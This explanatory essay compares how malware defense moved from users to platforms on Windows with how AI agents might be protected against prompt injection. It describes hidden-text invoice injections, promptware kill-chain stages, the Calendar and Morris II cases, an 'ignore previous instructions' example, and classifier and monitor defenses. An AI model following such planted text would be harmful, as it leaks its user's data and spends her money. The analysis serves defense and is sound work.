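# Moving malware defense from users to platforms: what it offers for securing AI agents

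## Malware, AI agents and the argument from one to the other

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the person whose device runs it. It includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs; worms, which spread between machines on their own; trojans, which pose as something useful; and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. In the 1990s, people who wanted to protect a home computer usually bought, installed and updated an antivirus program. Much of the protection now comes with the device, because over about thirty years most of that work passed to operating systems, web browsers and app stores. These are platforms, layers that others build on and that can impose rules on those who do.

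AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email, running commands or buying things. Agents have permission to act for their users, but they also read web pages, messages and documents from strangers, who can write text that makes an agent act against its user. Some security researchers now describe such attacks as a form of malware. If they are right, the history of the personal computer may be a guide to who should defend agents, and with what tools.

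### How malware gets in and what it gains

Security engineers use "endpoint" to mean a device people use directly, such as a laptop or phone, as opposed to a server or network. Malware often reaches an endpoint because somebody runs it, for example by opening an attachment that looks like an invoice but is a program, or by installing a free game with malware hidden inside. Opening a document can also be enough if the program that displays it has a flaw that lets a specially crafted file run the sender's code. Worms exploit similar flaws in software that accepts network connections, so they can spread without anyone opening a file.

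Once inside a traditional desktop system, malware runs with the authority of the user who started it. Without any further effort, it can open any file she can open, send mail from her account and record what she types. When it tries to open a file, the operating system allows it because the user has permission. Some malware then tries to gain administrator rights, sets itself to start whenever the machine restarts, and contacts its operator for instructions.

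### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, defines agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. It describes an agent as having one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and an environment on which the tools act. Some tools retrieve information, for example by searching the web or reading a file, while others change the environment by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

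The model itself only produces text. Around it runs the harness, the ordinary software that feeds it text and carries out the actions it requests. Model and harness work in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a request for an action, such as opening a particular email.
3. The harness carries out the action.
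4. The harness adds the result, here the text of the email, to what the model has already read, and the model writes its next request.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. In conventional software, a programmer largely fixes the sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent's model can choose each step based on what it has just read. This is why one assistant can handle tasks that nobody programmed. Kim and colleagues point out that the more freely an agent chooses its steps, and the more outside material it reads, the more openings attackers have to redirect it.

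Prompt injection uses the fourth step of the loop. It is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, 2026). At that time the attacker was typically the user, who typed something like "ignore previous instructions" to make a chatbot misbehave. In 2023 researchers demonstrated an indirect version, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email and the user is the victim. One such page can affect everyone whose agent retrieves it.

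A hijacked agent, one that acts on an attacker's instructions while holding its user's authority, is an example of what computer scientists call a confused deputy. This is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the place to store some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An agent can perform a much wider range of tasks than that compiler could.

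### The invoice

Suppose a self-employed designer uses an assistant for her paperwork. She has let it read and send email from her account, access a folder of her contracts, bank statements and tax returns, and charge her payment card. On Monday she asks it to pay the week's bills. One email in her inbox contains a $240 invoice from what appears to be a printing company.

The sender has added a paragraph addressed to the assistant below the total, in white text on a white background. The sender claims that the accounts department needs the customer's latest tax return to verify the payment, and gives an address to send it to. The sender also says that the amount due is now $940, payable through a link, and that the assistant doesn't need to trouble the customer with these details.

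If the designer opens the file, she sees a one-page bill for $240. The harness extracts all the text, including the white letters, and passes it to the model. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it requests a search of the folder, then an email with the tax return attached, then a charge of $940. The harness performs all three because the designer has given the assistant permission to take actions like these. The email looks like an ordinary message from her account to her mail provider, and her card issuer treats the payment as one she arranged. Nobody has installed a program, exploited a software bug or stolen a password.

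Hiding text like this is a known technique. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions in a color that closely matches the background, and others in Unicode characters that a model can interpret but an application often does not display. They also point out that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker who wants something plainly harmful has to get past that training as well. If the injected text asks only for things the model would do in its ordinary work, getting the text in front of it may be enough. This matters for the invoice because emailing documents and paying bills are tasks this assistant is meant to do.

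A bank may be able to refund the designer's money, but nobody can undo the loss of the tax return.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Assistants with roughly this combination of access became consumer products in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to the $20 plan on December 2, and that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses that include catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, which requires the agent to read bills sent by an outside party.

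OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system in which the agent has no access to the actual card details and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. A check like this would give the designer a chance to notice the $940, but it applies to purchases and would do nothing about the tax return. Steele adds that the eventual goal is for the agents to have more control over buying. Dots will also soon get their own email addresses so that users can copy them in on conversations, Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Depending on how OpenAI filters incoming mail, this could also give strangers a more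 direct way to send text to an agent.

Meta's rival, Muse, became available on September 8. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of adopters used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200, and Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week. The number of people who set up agents overstates regular use. Internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. Even at the lower figure, millions of people are using agents that can spend money and read what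 strangers write.

Attackers can abuse such a product without prompt injection, because agents are software and also have the security problems of older software. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that in November researchers found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a Muse user's chats.

### Hijacking as malware

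The security researchers Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi make the fullest case for treating hijacking as malware. They propose the word "promptware" for text, image or audio input that exploits an application's language model to carry out malicious activity. The term does not cover conventional exploits of AI products. The researchers also borrow the kill chain, a standard way of dividing an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Their version has seven stages, each with a rough counterpart in ordinary malware.

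| Stage | In a hijacked agent | In ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters what the model reads | Hostile code reaches the device |
| Privilege escalation | Wording known as a jailbreak gets the model past limits from its training or its developer | A program moves from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's |
| Reconnaissance | The text leads the model to list the files, tools and accounts within reach | The attacker studies the target, usually before breaking in |
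| Persistence | The text stays in a mailbox, a document or the agent's saved memory and takes effect again later | The program starts again with the machine |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from a source the attacker controls | The program contacts a server for orders |
| Lateral movement | The text spreads to other agents, applications or people | The program spreads to other machines |
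| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, spends money or runs code | The program steals, extorts or destroys |

A plain-language version of the analysis by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, retells two cases that illustrate the stages. In the first, researchers hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, and the instructions led it to open Zoom and stream the victim's camera. The second is an email worm that its creators called Morris II. A message induced an email assistant to copy the message, along with private data, into new emails it was drafting. When the user sent those emails, the recipients' assistants were exposed to the same message.

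Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents dated from February 2023 to January 2026. According to their abstract, at least 21 passed through four or more stages, though their breakdown by period adds up to 22: none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case passed through more than five stages. Several closely resemble the invoice. In EchoLeak, from June 2025, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak data without the user clicking anything. In January 2026, an uploaded document caused Notion AI to leak personnel data.

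These numbers show that multistage attacks on widely used products are possible. They are weaker evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks, because the researchers selected prominent cases, most of which are demonstrations by other security researchers. The upward trend partly reflects what researchers thought to try and what newer products allowed an agent to do.

The stage count also depends on generous definitions. A hostile email that remains in the inbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again, counts as persistence, so a single message that overrides the model's instructions and causes one leak has already passed through four stages. Some of the stages that make conventional malware hard to remove are rare in the sample. Only two cases kept an agent under remote control through prompts alone. Several others kept control by having the agent run code and then installing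 ordinary malware.

Malware and prompt injection also differ in mechanism. A malicious program executes the same instructions each time it runs, whereas injected text works only when the model follows it, so an invoice containing such text might fail one day and succeed the next. The two attacks are most alike in their result, since both let the attacker use somebody else's authority to read and send information, spend money and spread the attack.

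### The argument for copying the endpoint shift

Schneier and colleagues conclude from the comparison that defenders should assume hostile text will get in and concentrate on breaking the chain at later stages. This advice covers where to put defenses but leaves open who should build them. The history of endpoints suggests an answer, and the argument runs as follows.

1. Users cannot defend themselves. The designer cannot see white text on a white page, and she uses an assistant precisely so that she does not have to study every invoice. Nor can she easily judge the product in advance. Meta's explanation of how far people can trust its agent, Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), is a twenty-minute read.
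2. The platform sits where it can stop attacks. For an agent, the platform is the product whose harness fetches the invoice, searches the folder and submits the payment. Its operator can set rules for every one of those steps, for all users at once.
3. Platform mechanisms reduced malware on endpoints. This is a historical claim about cause and effect. It requires more than the observation that platforms took over the work.
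4. Agents are like endpoints in the respects that made those mechanisms work. A resemblance between the harms is not enough here. If a mechanism worked because an operating system could identify a program's publisher, say, or confine the program to its own files, then agents must offer something equivalent.
5. Therefore platforms should carry the defense of agents.

The conclusion can mean only that platforms should do the protective work, or that they should also pay when it fails. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second. All four premises need testing, and the fourth needs to be tested separately for each mechanism.

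## From antivirus that users installed to protection that comes with the system

Windows provides the best evidence on whether platform mechanisms reduced malware. It was the main target of malware, and Microsoft took over protection in distinct steps, publishing infection figures as it went. Those figures partly support the idea that these mechanisms helped, but they also suggest that a platform's protection lapses easily when someone else has a reason to switch it off.

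### Antivirus as a product

Commercial antivirus dates from the late 1980s. In 1987, John McAfee founded the company named after him, and Symantec released Norton AntiVirus in the early 1990s. Customers had to keep fetching new lists of known viruses, at first on disks and later over the internet. If they stopped, the program still ran but missed most newer malware. Microsoft included a licensed antivirus program with its MS-DOS 6 operating system in 1993 but left it out of Windows 95.

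By early 2005 Symantec and McAfee had built billion-dollar businesses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Microsoft’s AntiVirus Strategy Secure?* Microsoft had just released its own security tools as free downloads and said it had no plans to bundle them with Windows. Seven years later, it included a full antivirus program in Windows 8.

### Worms and the firewall

Much of the pressure on Microsoft came from worms. Code Red and Nimda spread across the internet in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent his staff a memo that made security the company's top priority. Slammer and Blaster spread in 2003, and Sasser in 2004.

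The Blaster worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in mid-July 2003. Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* that it began spreading in the second week of August and required no mistake from users beyond leaving the fix uninstalled. Since 2001, Windows XP had included a firewall (a program that filters network traffic) that dropped any incoming traffic the computer had not asked for. People who had turned it on were not vulnerable to Blaster, as Microsoft often pointed out, according to eWEEK's *Windows XP SP2s Firewall Will Be in Your Face*.

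Most people had no reason to know the firewall existed. It was off unless a setup wizard had turned it on, and anyone else who wanted it had to open the advanced settings of each network connection and tick a box (Microsoft, 2004). After Blaster, Microsoft decided to ship XP with the firewall on. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, said that leaving it off had probably been the right decision when XP first shipped. Russ Cooper, a security expert and longtime critic of Microsoft, said the company had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

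Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, followed in August 2004. It turned on a redesigned firewall for every connection, including any the user added later. The new firewall also protected the computer during startup, when the older one had left it briefly exposed to the network. Users could now allow a program by name without knowing which network ports it used. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that the defaults changed because security features were hard to find and people often ignored them for fear that something might break. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert to the public, said the firewall would help against worms.

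Seltzer (2004), in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, argued that a firewall like this in the original Windows XP would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster and Sasser. This claim is counterfactual but well supported. For almost two years, every copy of XP had included a setting that could stop Blaster, but the worm still spread widely because the setting was off.

However, the firewall drops only traffic that nobody requested. It doesn't stop attachments that users open or programs they download, and criminals relied increasingly on both. It also wouldn't stop the hidden paragraph in the designer's invoice, because her assistant requests the message from her mail provider.

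### Automatic updating

Blaster infected computers that lacked a fix released a month earlier. Automatic updating addresses this delay. A service on the computer regularly checks the vendor's server for applicable updates, downloads them, verifies that they come from the vendor, and installs them, sometimes after a restart. Windows has offered this since 2000. Service Pack 2 prompted users to turn it on, and Windows 10, released in 2015, let home users postpone updates but not refuse them permanently. Microsoft also uses automatic updates to deliver new lists of malware to its antivirus program.

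Some users resisted the built-in protections. A Microsoft developer blog recounts that *PC Magazine* advised readers to turn off automatic updates and the firewall to make Windows XP start faster. Updates also required restarts that interrupted people's work, and occasionally broke a program they needed. In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry hit more than a quarter of a million computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

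Most of this difficulty disappears for an agent that runs on its maker's servers, because the maker can change the harness for every user in an afternoon and no user can decline the change. Agents that people install on their own computers still depend on updates reaching each machine.

### Available, free and default

Default protection works from the first time a device starts, updates itself, and continues until the user deliberately turns it off or replaces it. Protection can be available, and even free, without being the default. The original Windows XP included a firewall, but users had to turn it on. Microsoft Security Essentials, an antivirus program released in 2009, was free, but people with Windows 7 or Vista had to know about it and download it, as Microsoft was still explaining in 2014.

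Windows 8 went on sale in October 2012 with an expanded Windows Defender. Earlier versions dealt with spyware and other unwanted programs, but this one also covered viruses, worms and the rest of Microsoft's malware list, and scanned files as the computer used them. Symantec stood to lose customers to Defender, but its *Windows 8 Security* explains that Microsoft wanted to protect people who would not install even a free security program. It adds that Defender did poorly in tests against many paid products. That may well have been true, but it mattered little for people who would otherwise have had no antivirus.

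| Date | Protection on Windows | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s onward | Antivirus from McAfee, Symantec and others | Buy it, install it and keep it updated |
| 2001 | Firewall in the original Windows XP | Find the setting and turn it on |
| 2004 | Firewall in Service Pack 2 | Install the service pack |
| 2009 | Microsoft Security Essentials | Download it |
| 2012 | Full antivirus in Windows 8 | Nothing, unless the PC maker had installed a trial of another product |
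| By 2017 | Defender in Windows 10 takes over when another product lapses | Nothing |

Other protections moved into platforms over the same years. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and offered only apps that it had reviewed and signed. Google released its Chrome browser the same year and ran web pages inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

### Why people went without

Most buyers of a new PC started out protected against malware, but some later lost that protection. Jason Garms, who managed the Windows reliability and security team, gave figures for Windows 7 in *Protecting you from malware*, a 2011 post explaining the plans for Windows 8. Shortly after Windows 7 went on sale in October 2009, nearly every computer running it had up-to-date antivirus software. A year later at least 24% did not, and computers that lost protection tended to go without it for a long time.

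Garms thought expiring trials were the likely reason. Antivirus companies paid PC makers to install their products, which ran free for 30, 60 or 90 days. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* explains that if the owner didn't then subscribe, the program kept running without updates on new threats.

This arrangement continued under Windows 8. Defender, the system's default antivirus, stayed off when a PC came with another company's trial. According to ESET (2012), itself an antivirus company, Microsoft had made it easy for PC makers to disable Defender so they could keep collecting those payments, which came to millions of dollars. As a result, expired antivirus accounted for more than half of the Windows 8 users without protection, according to Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers*.

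Windows did warn people when their protection lapsed, and many of them took no action. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on laziness. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ignoring security advice can be rational because everybody who follows it pays in effort, every day, while only would-be victims gain. Suppose a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack each year and each loses *H*. Advice that lowers *p* by Δ*p* is worth following only if

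cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley applied this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and assumed that each spent ten hours sorting out the consequences, an average loss of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if this advice works perfectly, it takes about 160 times as much time as it saves. American banks usually refund stolen money, which reduces its effect on this comparison.

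The result depends on how much a victim loses, and it could change if the calculation counted harm to other people, such as those who receive spam from an infected computer, which it leaves out. Herley also did not examine antivirus software, but his argument still applies well to the designer. If she receives 20 invoices a month and spends a minute checking each for hidden text, the checks take four hours a year. If she would lose ten hours to a hijacking, the checks are worthwhile only if they prevent at least one every two and a half years. She might lose far more than ten hours to a stolen tax return, and the checks would then be worthwhile at a lower risk.

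When protection is on by default, it takes almost no effort from each user. This lowers the left side of Herley's inequality, so the protection can be worthwhile even against a rare attack.

### What the infection figures can support

*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* (Alyias, Henry and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of going without antivirus protection. Its data came from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, which Windows downloads each month to remove selected common malware. On computers whose administrators had agreed to share data, the tool also recorded whether up-to-date antivirus was running.

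In the second half of 2012, about 24% of the computers scanned each month were unprotected. Depending on the month, the tool removed malware from 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to be infected. The next report, which compared computers that never had protection with those that always did, found a ratio of 7.1.

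Windows 8 had by far the lowest share of unprotected computers, at 8.1% for the 32-bit edition and 7.0% for the 64-bit edition, compared with 32.3% and 28.2% for the original release of Windows 7. Alyias and colleagues attributed much of the difference to Windows 8's built-in antivirus. They also noted that Windows 8 had been on sale for only about two months, so fewer antivirus trials had run out and fewer people had switched protection off.

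There are several reasons not to treat the 5.5 as the effect of antivirus software:

- Some malware disables antivirus programs. An infected computer may then count as unprotected because of the infection, which reverses cause and effect.
- Some people turn protection off so that they can run pirated software, and pirated software often carries malware. These people would probably have more infections in any case.
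- Careful users differ from careless ones in many ways. Computers with the Windows 7 service pack were much more likely to have antivirus than those without it, although neither version had it built in. The same people seem to install updates and renew subscriptions.
- The removal tool looks only for selected malware that Microsoft already knows about. Infections that Microsoft's products miss altogether do not appear in either group.

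The ratio also varied widely by country. It was 14.0 in Georgia and 11.7 in Pakistan but only 1.6 in South Korea, where a wave of fake security programs and related malware hit protected and unprotected computers in similar proportions. Microsoft, which controlled the data, also had an interest in the result because it was promoting a new operating system feature, built-in antivirus.

Later figures address some of these objections. For the first half of 2014, Microsoft separated computers with expired antivirus from those with none, counting only Windows 8 and 8.1 machines outside managed company networks. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives infection rates of 0.6% with current protection, 2.2% with expired protection and 2.4% with none. People whose trial has run out have not usually turned off their antivirus to run pirated programs,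 and malware has not disabled it. Yet they were infected almost as often as people with no protection. They might still be less careful than people who renew, but the result makes it more likely that current antivirus prevented a good share of infections.

A rough version of Herley's calculation is also possible for antivirus, using the 2012 figures. The gap between the two groups was around ten infections per 1,000 computers each month, or about 12 per 100 computers each year. If protection accounts for the whole gap and each infection takes ten hours to clean up, antivirus saves its user 72 minutes a year, or about 12 seconds a day. At the $14.50 an hour that Herley uses, this is worth roughly $17 a year. By this estimate, which ignores stolen money and lost files, a free program that needs no attention is clearly worth having, but it was not foolish to refuse to pay more than $17 a year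 for a subscription.

It is uncertain how far defaults closed the gap over the longer run. In early 2014, 9.3% of Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks were running expired antivirus. That is more than the entire unprotected share at the launch of Windows 8, though the two figures cover somewhat different groups of machines. Windows 8.1 had already added a final prompt for people who declined to renew, and Windows 10 later turned Defender on automatically when another product stopped working. By 2017, however, Microsoft's reports no longer included the overall share of unprotected computers, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report (SIR) Volume 22 Highlights (Jan-Mar 2017)* (2017).

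The history therefore supports some parts of the premise better than others. There is strong evidence that a firewall on by default would have stopped particular worms, and good evidence that built-in antivirus reached people who would otherwise have had none. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of any later fall in infections came from defaults, because Windows gained many other defenses over the same years.

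### Rivals and the kernel

A platform that includes its own security product competes with companies that sell one and controls the access those companies need. Much of the conflict has been over the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the whole machine. Antivirus companies wanted their software to run there so that it could monitor everything and malware could not easily shut it down.

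The 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, which Microsoft was preparing in 2006, included PatchGuard, a feature that prevents other software from altering the kernel. Hines (2006), in *Microsoft Security Antitrust Concerns Heat Up*, reported complaints from McAfee and Symantec that PatchGuard would block techniques their products relied on while Microsoft built a rival business. Microsoft replied that attackers were using the same techniques to hide malware in the kernel, and that its own security products would follow the same rule. Under pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft agreed that autumn to provide approved interfaces that would let outside products do similar work.

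A second dispute concerned defaults. In June 2017 the Russian company Kaspersky complained to the European Commission and Germany's competition authority, alleging that upgrades to Windows 10 replaced rival antivirus programs with Defender and that Microsoft gave other companies too little time to adapt. Microsoft's *Partnering with the AV ecosystem to protect our Windows 10 customers* answers such criticism without naming Kaspersky. Microsoft wrote that about 95% of Windows 10 PCs had a compatible antivirus program when an update arrived that April. It acknowledged temporarily disabling parts of the few programs that were not ready, then prompting customers to install newer versions. Kaspersky dropped its complaints in August 2017 after Microsoft promised earlier access to updates and let antivirus companies show their own renewal notices.

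Both disputes involve a conflict of interest. A platform can cite security to justify weakening a competitor, and a competitor can use antitrust law to keep access that makes everyone less safe.

The danger of that access became clear on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike, whose security software many large organizations use, automatically sent out a faulty update. Because part of the software ran in the kernel, the error crashed whole computers instead of one program. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A Microsoft spokesman pointed to a 2009 understanding with the European Commission that gives security companies the same access to Windows as Microsoft's own products. Microsoft could also meet a duty of equal access by keeping its own products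 out of the kernel.

Microsoft has since moved in that direction. According to its *Preparing for what's next* (2025), antivirus companies have had to meet new requirements since April 2025 to keep signing their Windows drivers. In June 2025 Microsoft began a private preview of a system that lets antivirus programs work outside the kernel, where a bug would crash only the antivirus program. Microsoft still permits other companies' kernel drivers.

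The CrowdStrike outage showed that automatic updates can spread errors as efficiently as fixes. The faulty update reached fewer than 1% of Windows machines, and an equally bad update to protection that every machine has by default could do far more damage. Although the outage is sometimes cited as a reason to leave security to the platform, it is at least as much a warning about automatic updates.

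### Both stages at once for agents

Windows first included full antivirus about 25 years after the first commercial antivirus programs for PCs appeared. For agents, the protection that comes with the system arrived first, and the product that users install followed within four months.

On June 2, 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that Defender provides real-time protection against prompt injection. The protection is available to all Windows customers, including consumers who use Defender as their main antivirus. Since Defender turns itself on when no other antivirus is present, many people presumably have this protection without choosing it. The announcement gives no figure for how many attacks Defender stops. Microsoft also introduced containers that restrict what an agent can reach, but developers have to build these into their products.

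Antivirus companies are selling or giving away AI agent guards that users install themselves. Bitdefender (2026) announced one, AI Guardian, on September 30, and *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (Sugue, 2026) describes how it works. The free test version runs in the background on a Mac and connects to either Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, or OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. AI Guardian starts from a policy that lists permitted tools, files and actions. It compares each action the agent attempts with that policy, then allows, flags or blocks the action and records the decision. It analyzes prompts on the Mac but uses Bitdefender's servers for some checks, such as whether a web address has a bad reputation.

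Bitdefender cites independent research to show the need for AI Guardian. In that research, 20 leading agents faced more than 1,300 attempts to manipulate them through poisoned tools. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% against one model. The research measured the agents' own resistance, so it doesn't show how much AI Guardian would help.

More companies are offering similar products. Avast includes agent protection in both the free and paid versions of its security software, with instructions for turning it on. Norton's *FAQ* describes a guard for several programming tools and OpenClaw. On September 1, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a guard that runs on the endpoint. Bitdefender built AI Guardian mainly for technical users, who are probably the most able to manage without it. The designer is more like the PC owner who never renewed a trial, and she is unlikely to look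 for a second program to supervise her assistant.

The old dispute over access could also return. AI Guardian works through integrations with particular agents, so an agent's maker can decide which outside security tools may inspect its actions, much as Microsoft decides what may run in the kernel. The maker has almost complete control if the assistant runs entirely on its servers. The invoice would then go from the designer's mail provider to the maker's harness without passing through her laptop, so neither Defender nor AI Guardian could check it. The only default protection she could have is one that the assistant's maker supplies.

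## Detecting hostile files and hostile text

The maker of the designer's assistant could scan everything the assistant reads, as an antivirus program scans files. No antivirus program catches all malware, and a proof from the 1980s shows that none can without raising false alarms. Antivirus was still useful because the same malware tended to turn up on many computers and antivirus companies heard about it quickly. Hostile text differs in some of these respects.

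### How antivirus recognizes malware

The oldest detection method uses signatures, patterns that occur in known malware and preferably nowhere else. An analyst picks out a distinctive sequence of bytes from a captured sample and adds it to the list that customers' antivirus programs download. A signature can also be a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Two different files practically never share a hash, so false alarms are very rare, but malware authors can easily evade this check. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender and writes the blog text/plain, points out in *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023) that adding one byte to a malicious file changes its hash and turns it from "malicious" to "unknown."

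Heuristics are rules about features that many malicious files share, such as a program disguised as a font. The antivirus program adds up the suspicious features and blocks the file if the total passes a threshold. Machine-learning models do something similar with weights learned from large collections of files. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes small models that run on the customer's computer. Many of them specialize in one type of file that malware authors often abuse, such as Office macros.

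Behavior monitoring tracks what a program does as it runs. If a program opens hundreds of documents in a minute and replaces each with an encrypted copy, it is probably ransomware, whatever its bytes look like. This method can catch malware that nobody has seen before. However, it works only after the program has started, and some legitimate backup and encryption tools behave similarly.

Reputation services draw on other people's experience with a file. When someone runs a downloaded program, Microsoft's SmartScreen looks up its hash and checks whether a known publisher signed it. SmartScreen shows no warning if enough people have already downloaded the file without trouble. Microsoft tells developers that a new file can need several weeks and hundreds of clean installations before the warnings stop. Because SmartScreen warns about unknown files as well as bad ones, an attacker can't avoid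 a warning by adding a byte to change the file's hash.

Microsoft gives an example from April 2017 of several methods working together. A Windows user had downloaded a new variant of the Spora ransomware in a file called "Chrome font.exe."

1. Defender found no matching signature on the computer, but the file had suspicious features. Defender kept it from running and queried Microsoft's servers.
2. The servers replied in about a third of a second and requested a copy of the file.
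3. A machine-learning model on the servers put the probability that the file was malicious above 95%, and the servers generated a signature.
4. Eight seconds after the query, Defender quarantined the file. From then on it blocked the same file for every customer.

### Cohen's proof

The computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. The journal version, Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), followed three years later. The proof is by contradiction:

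1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, CV, that contains a copy of D and begins by running D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus," CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus," CV infects other programs.
4. If D answers "virus," then CV never infects anything, so D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus," then CV does infect other programs, and D is wrong again.

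So D cannot exist. The result rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. For example, a detector that flags every program misses no viruses, but it is useless.

Cohen also showed that the proof does not rule out detecting a particular virus. If a virus always has 1234567 as its first line, a short program can refuse to run any file that starts that way. An attacker who knows about this check can change the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that a defender can detect any given virus, but that an attacker can always get past a given detector.

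He did not think that watching behavior would avoid the problem, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even meets his definition of a virus. As a practical measure, he suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses, and looking for events that are rare in normal use.

### Why imperfect detection was useful

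By 2017, malware authors were constantly producing new variants of their files. *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Stewart, 2017), a presentation on Microsoft's antivirus work, reports that 96% of malware was seen only once. Signatures could still help, because these one-time threats accounted for only 55% of encounters, while threats seen more than 1,000 times accounted for 26%. A signature created after the first few reports of a common threat could protect nearly everyone who encountered it later. These figures exclude malware that Microsoft failed to detect.

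Detection also depended on reports. Microsoft received them from hundreds of millions of customers, most of whose computers sent them automatically. As the Spora case shows, a discovery on one computer could protect all the others within seconds, so an antivirus program that failed to protect the first victim could still protect later ones.

### Classifiers for hostile text

The closest counterpart for agents is a prompt-injection classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of ordinary and hostile text. When a tool returns a result, such as a web page or an email, the harness passes it to the classifier before the main model acts on it. If the classifier's score, typically between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, the harness discards the text or stops the task and asks the user what to do.

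Several companies already use such classifiers. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters its model's context. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page the agent in Google's Chrome browser sees. The classifier runs while the main model plans its next step, and Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

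Chrome also has a rough equivalent of behavior monitoring. A separate model reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web content, so hostile text on a page cannot reach it directly. A check like this might stop the designer's assistant from emailing a tax return when she asked it only to pay her bills. It would be less likely to catch the $940 payment, which looks like paying a bill.

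A classifier that reads the invoice has a different problem, which doesn't depend on Cohen's proof. The text alone may not show whether a request is hostile. A request for the latest tax return is routine if it comes from the designer's accountant and suspicious if it comes from a printing company, but the wording may be the same, and the classifier may not know who her accountant is. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that such classifiers do not usually catch fully developed attacks.

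### Whether hostile text recurs

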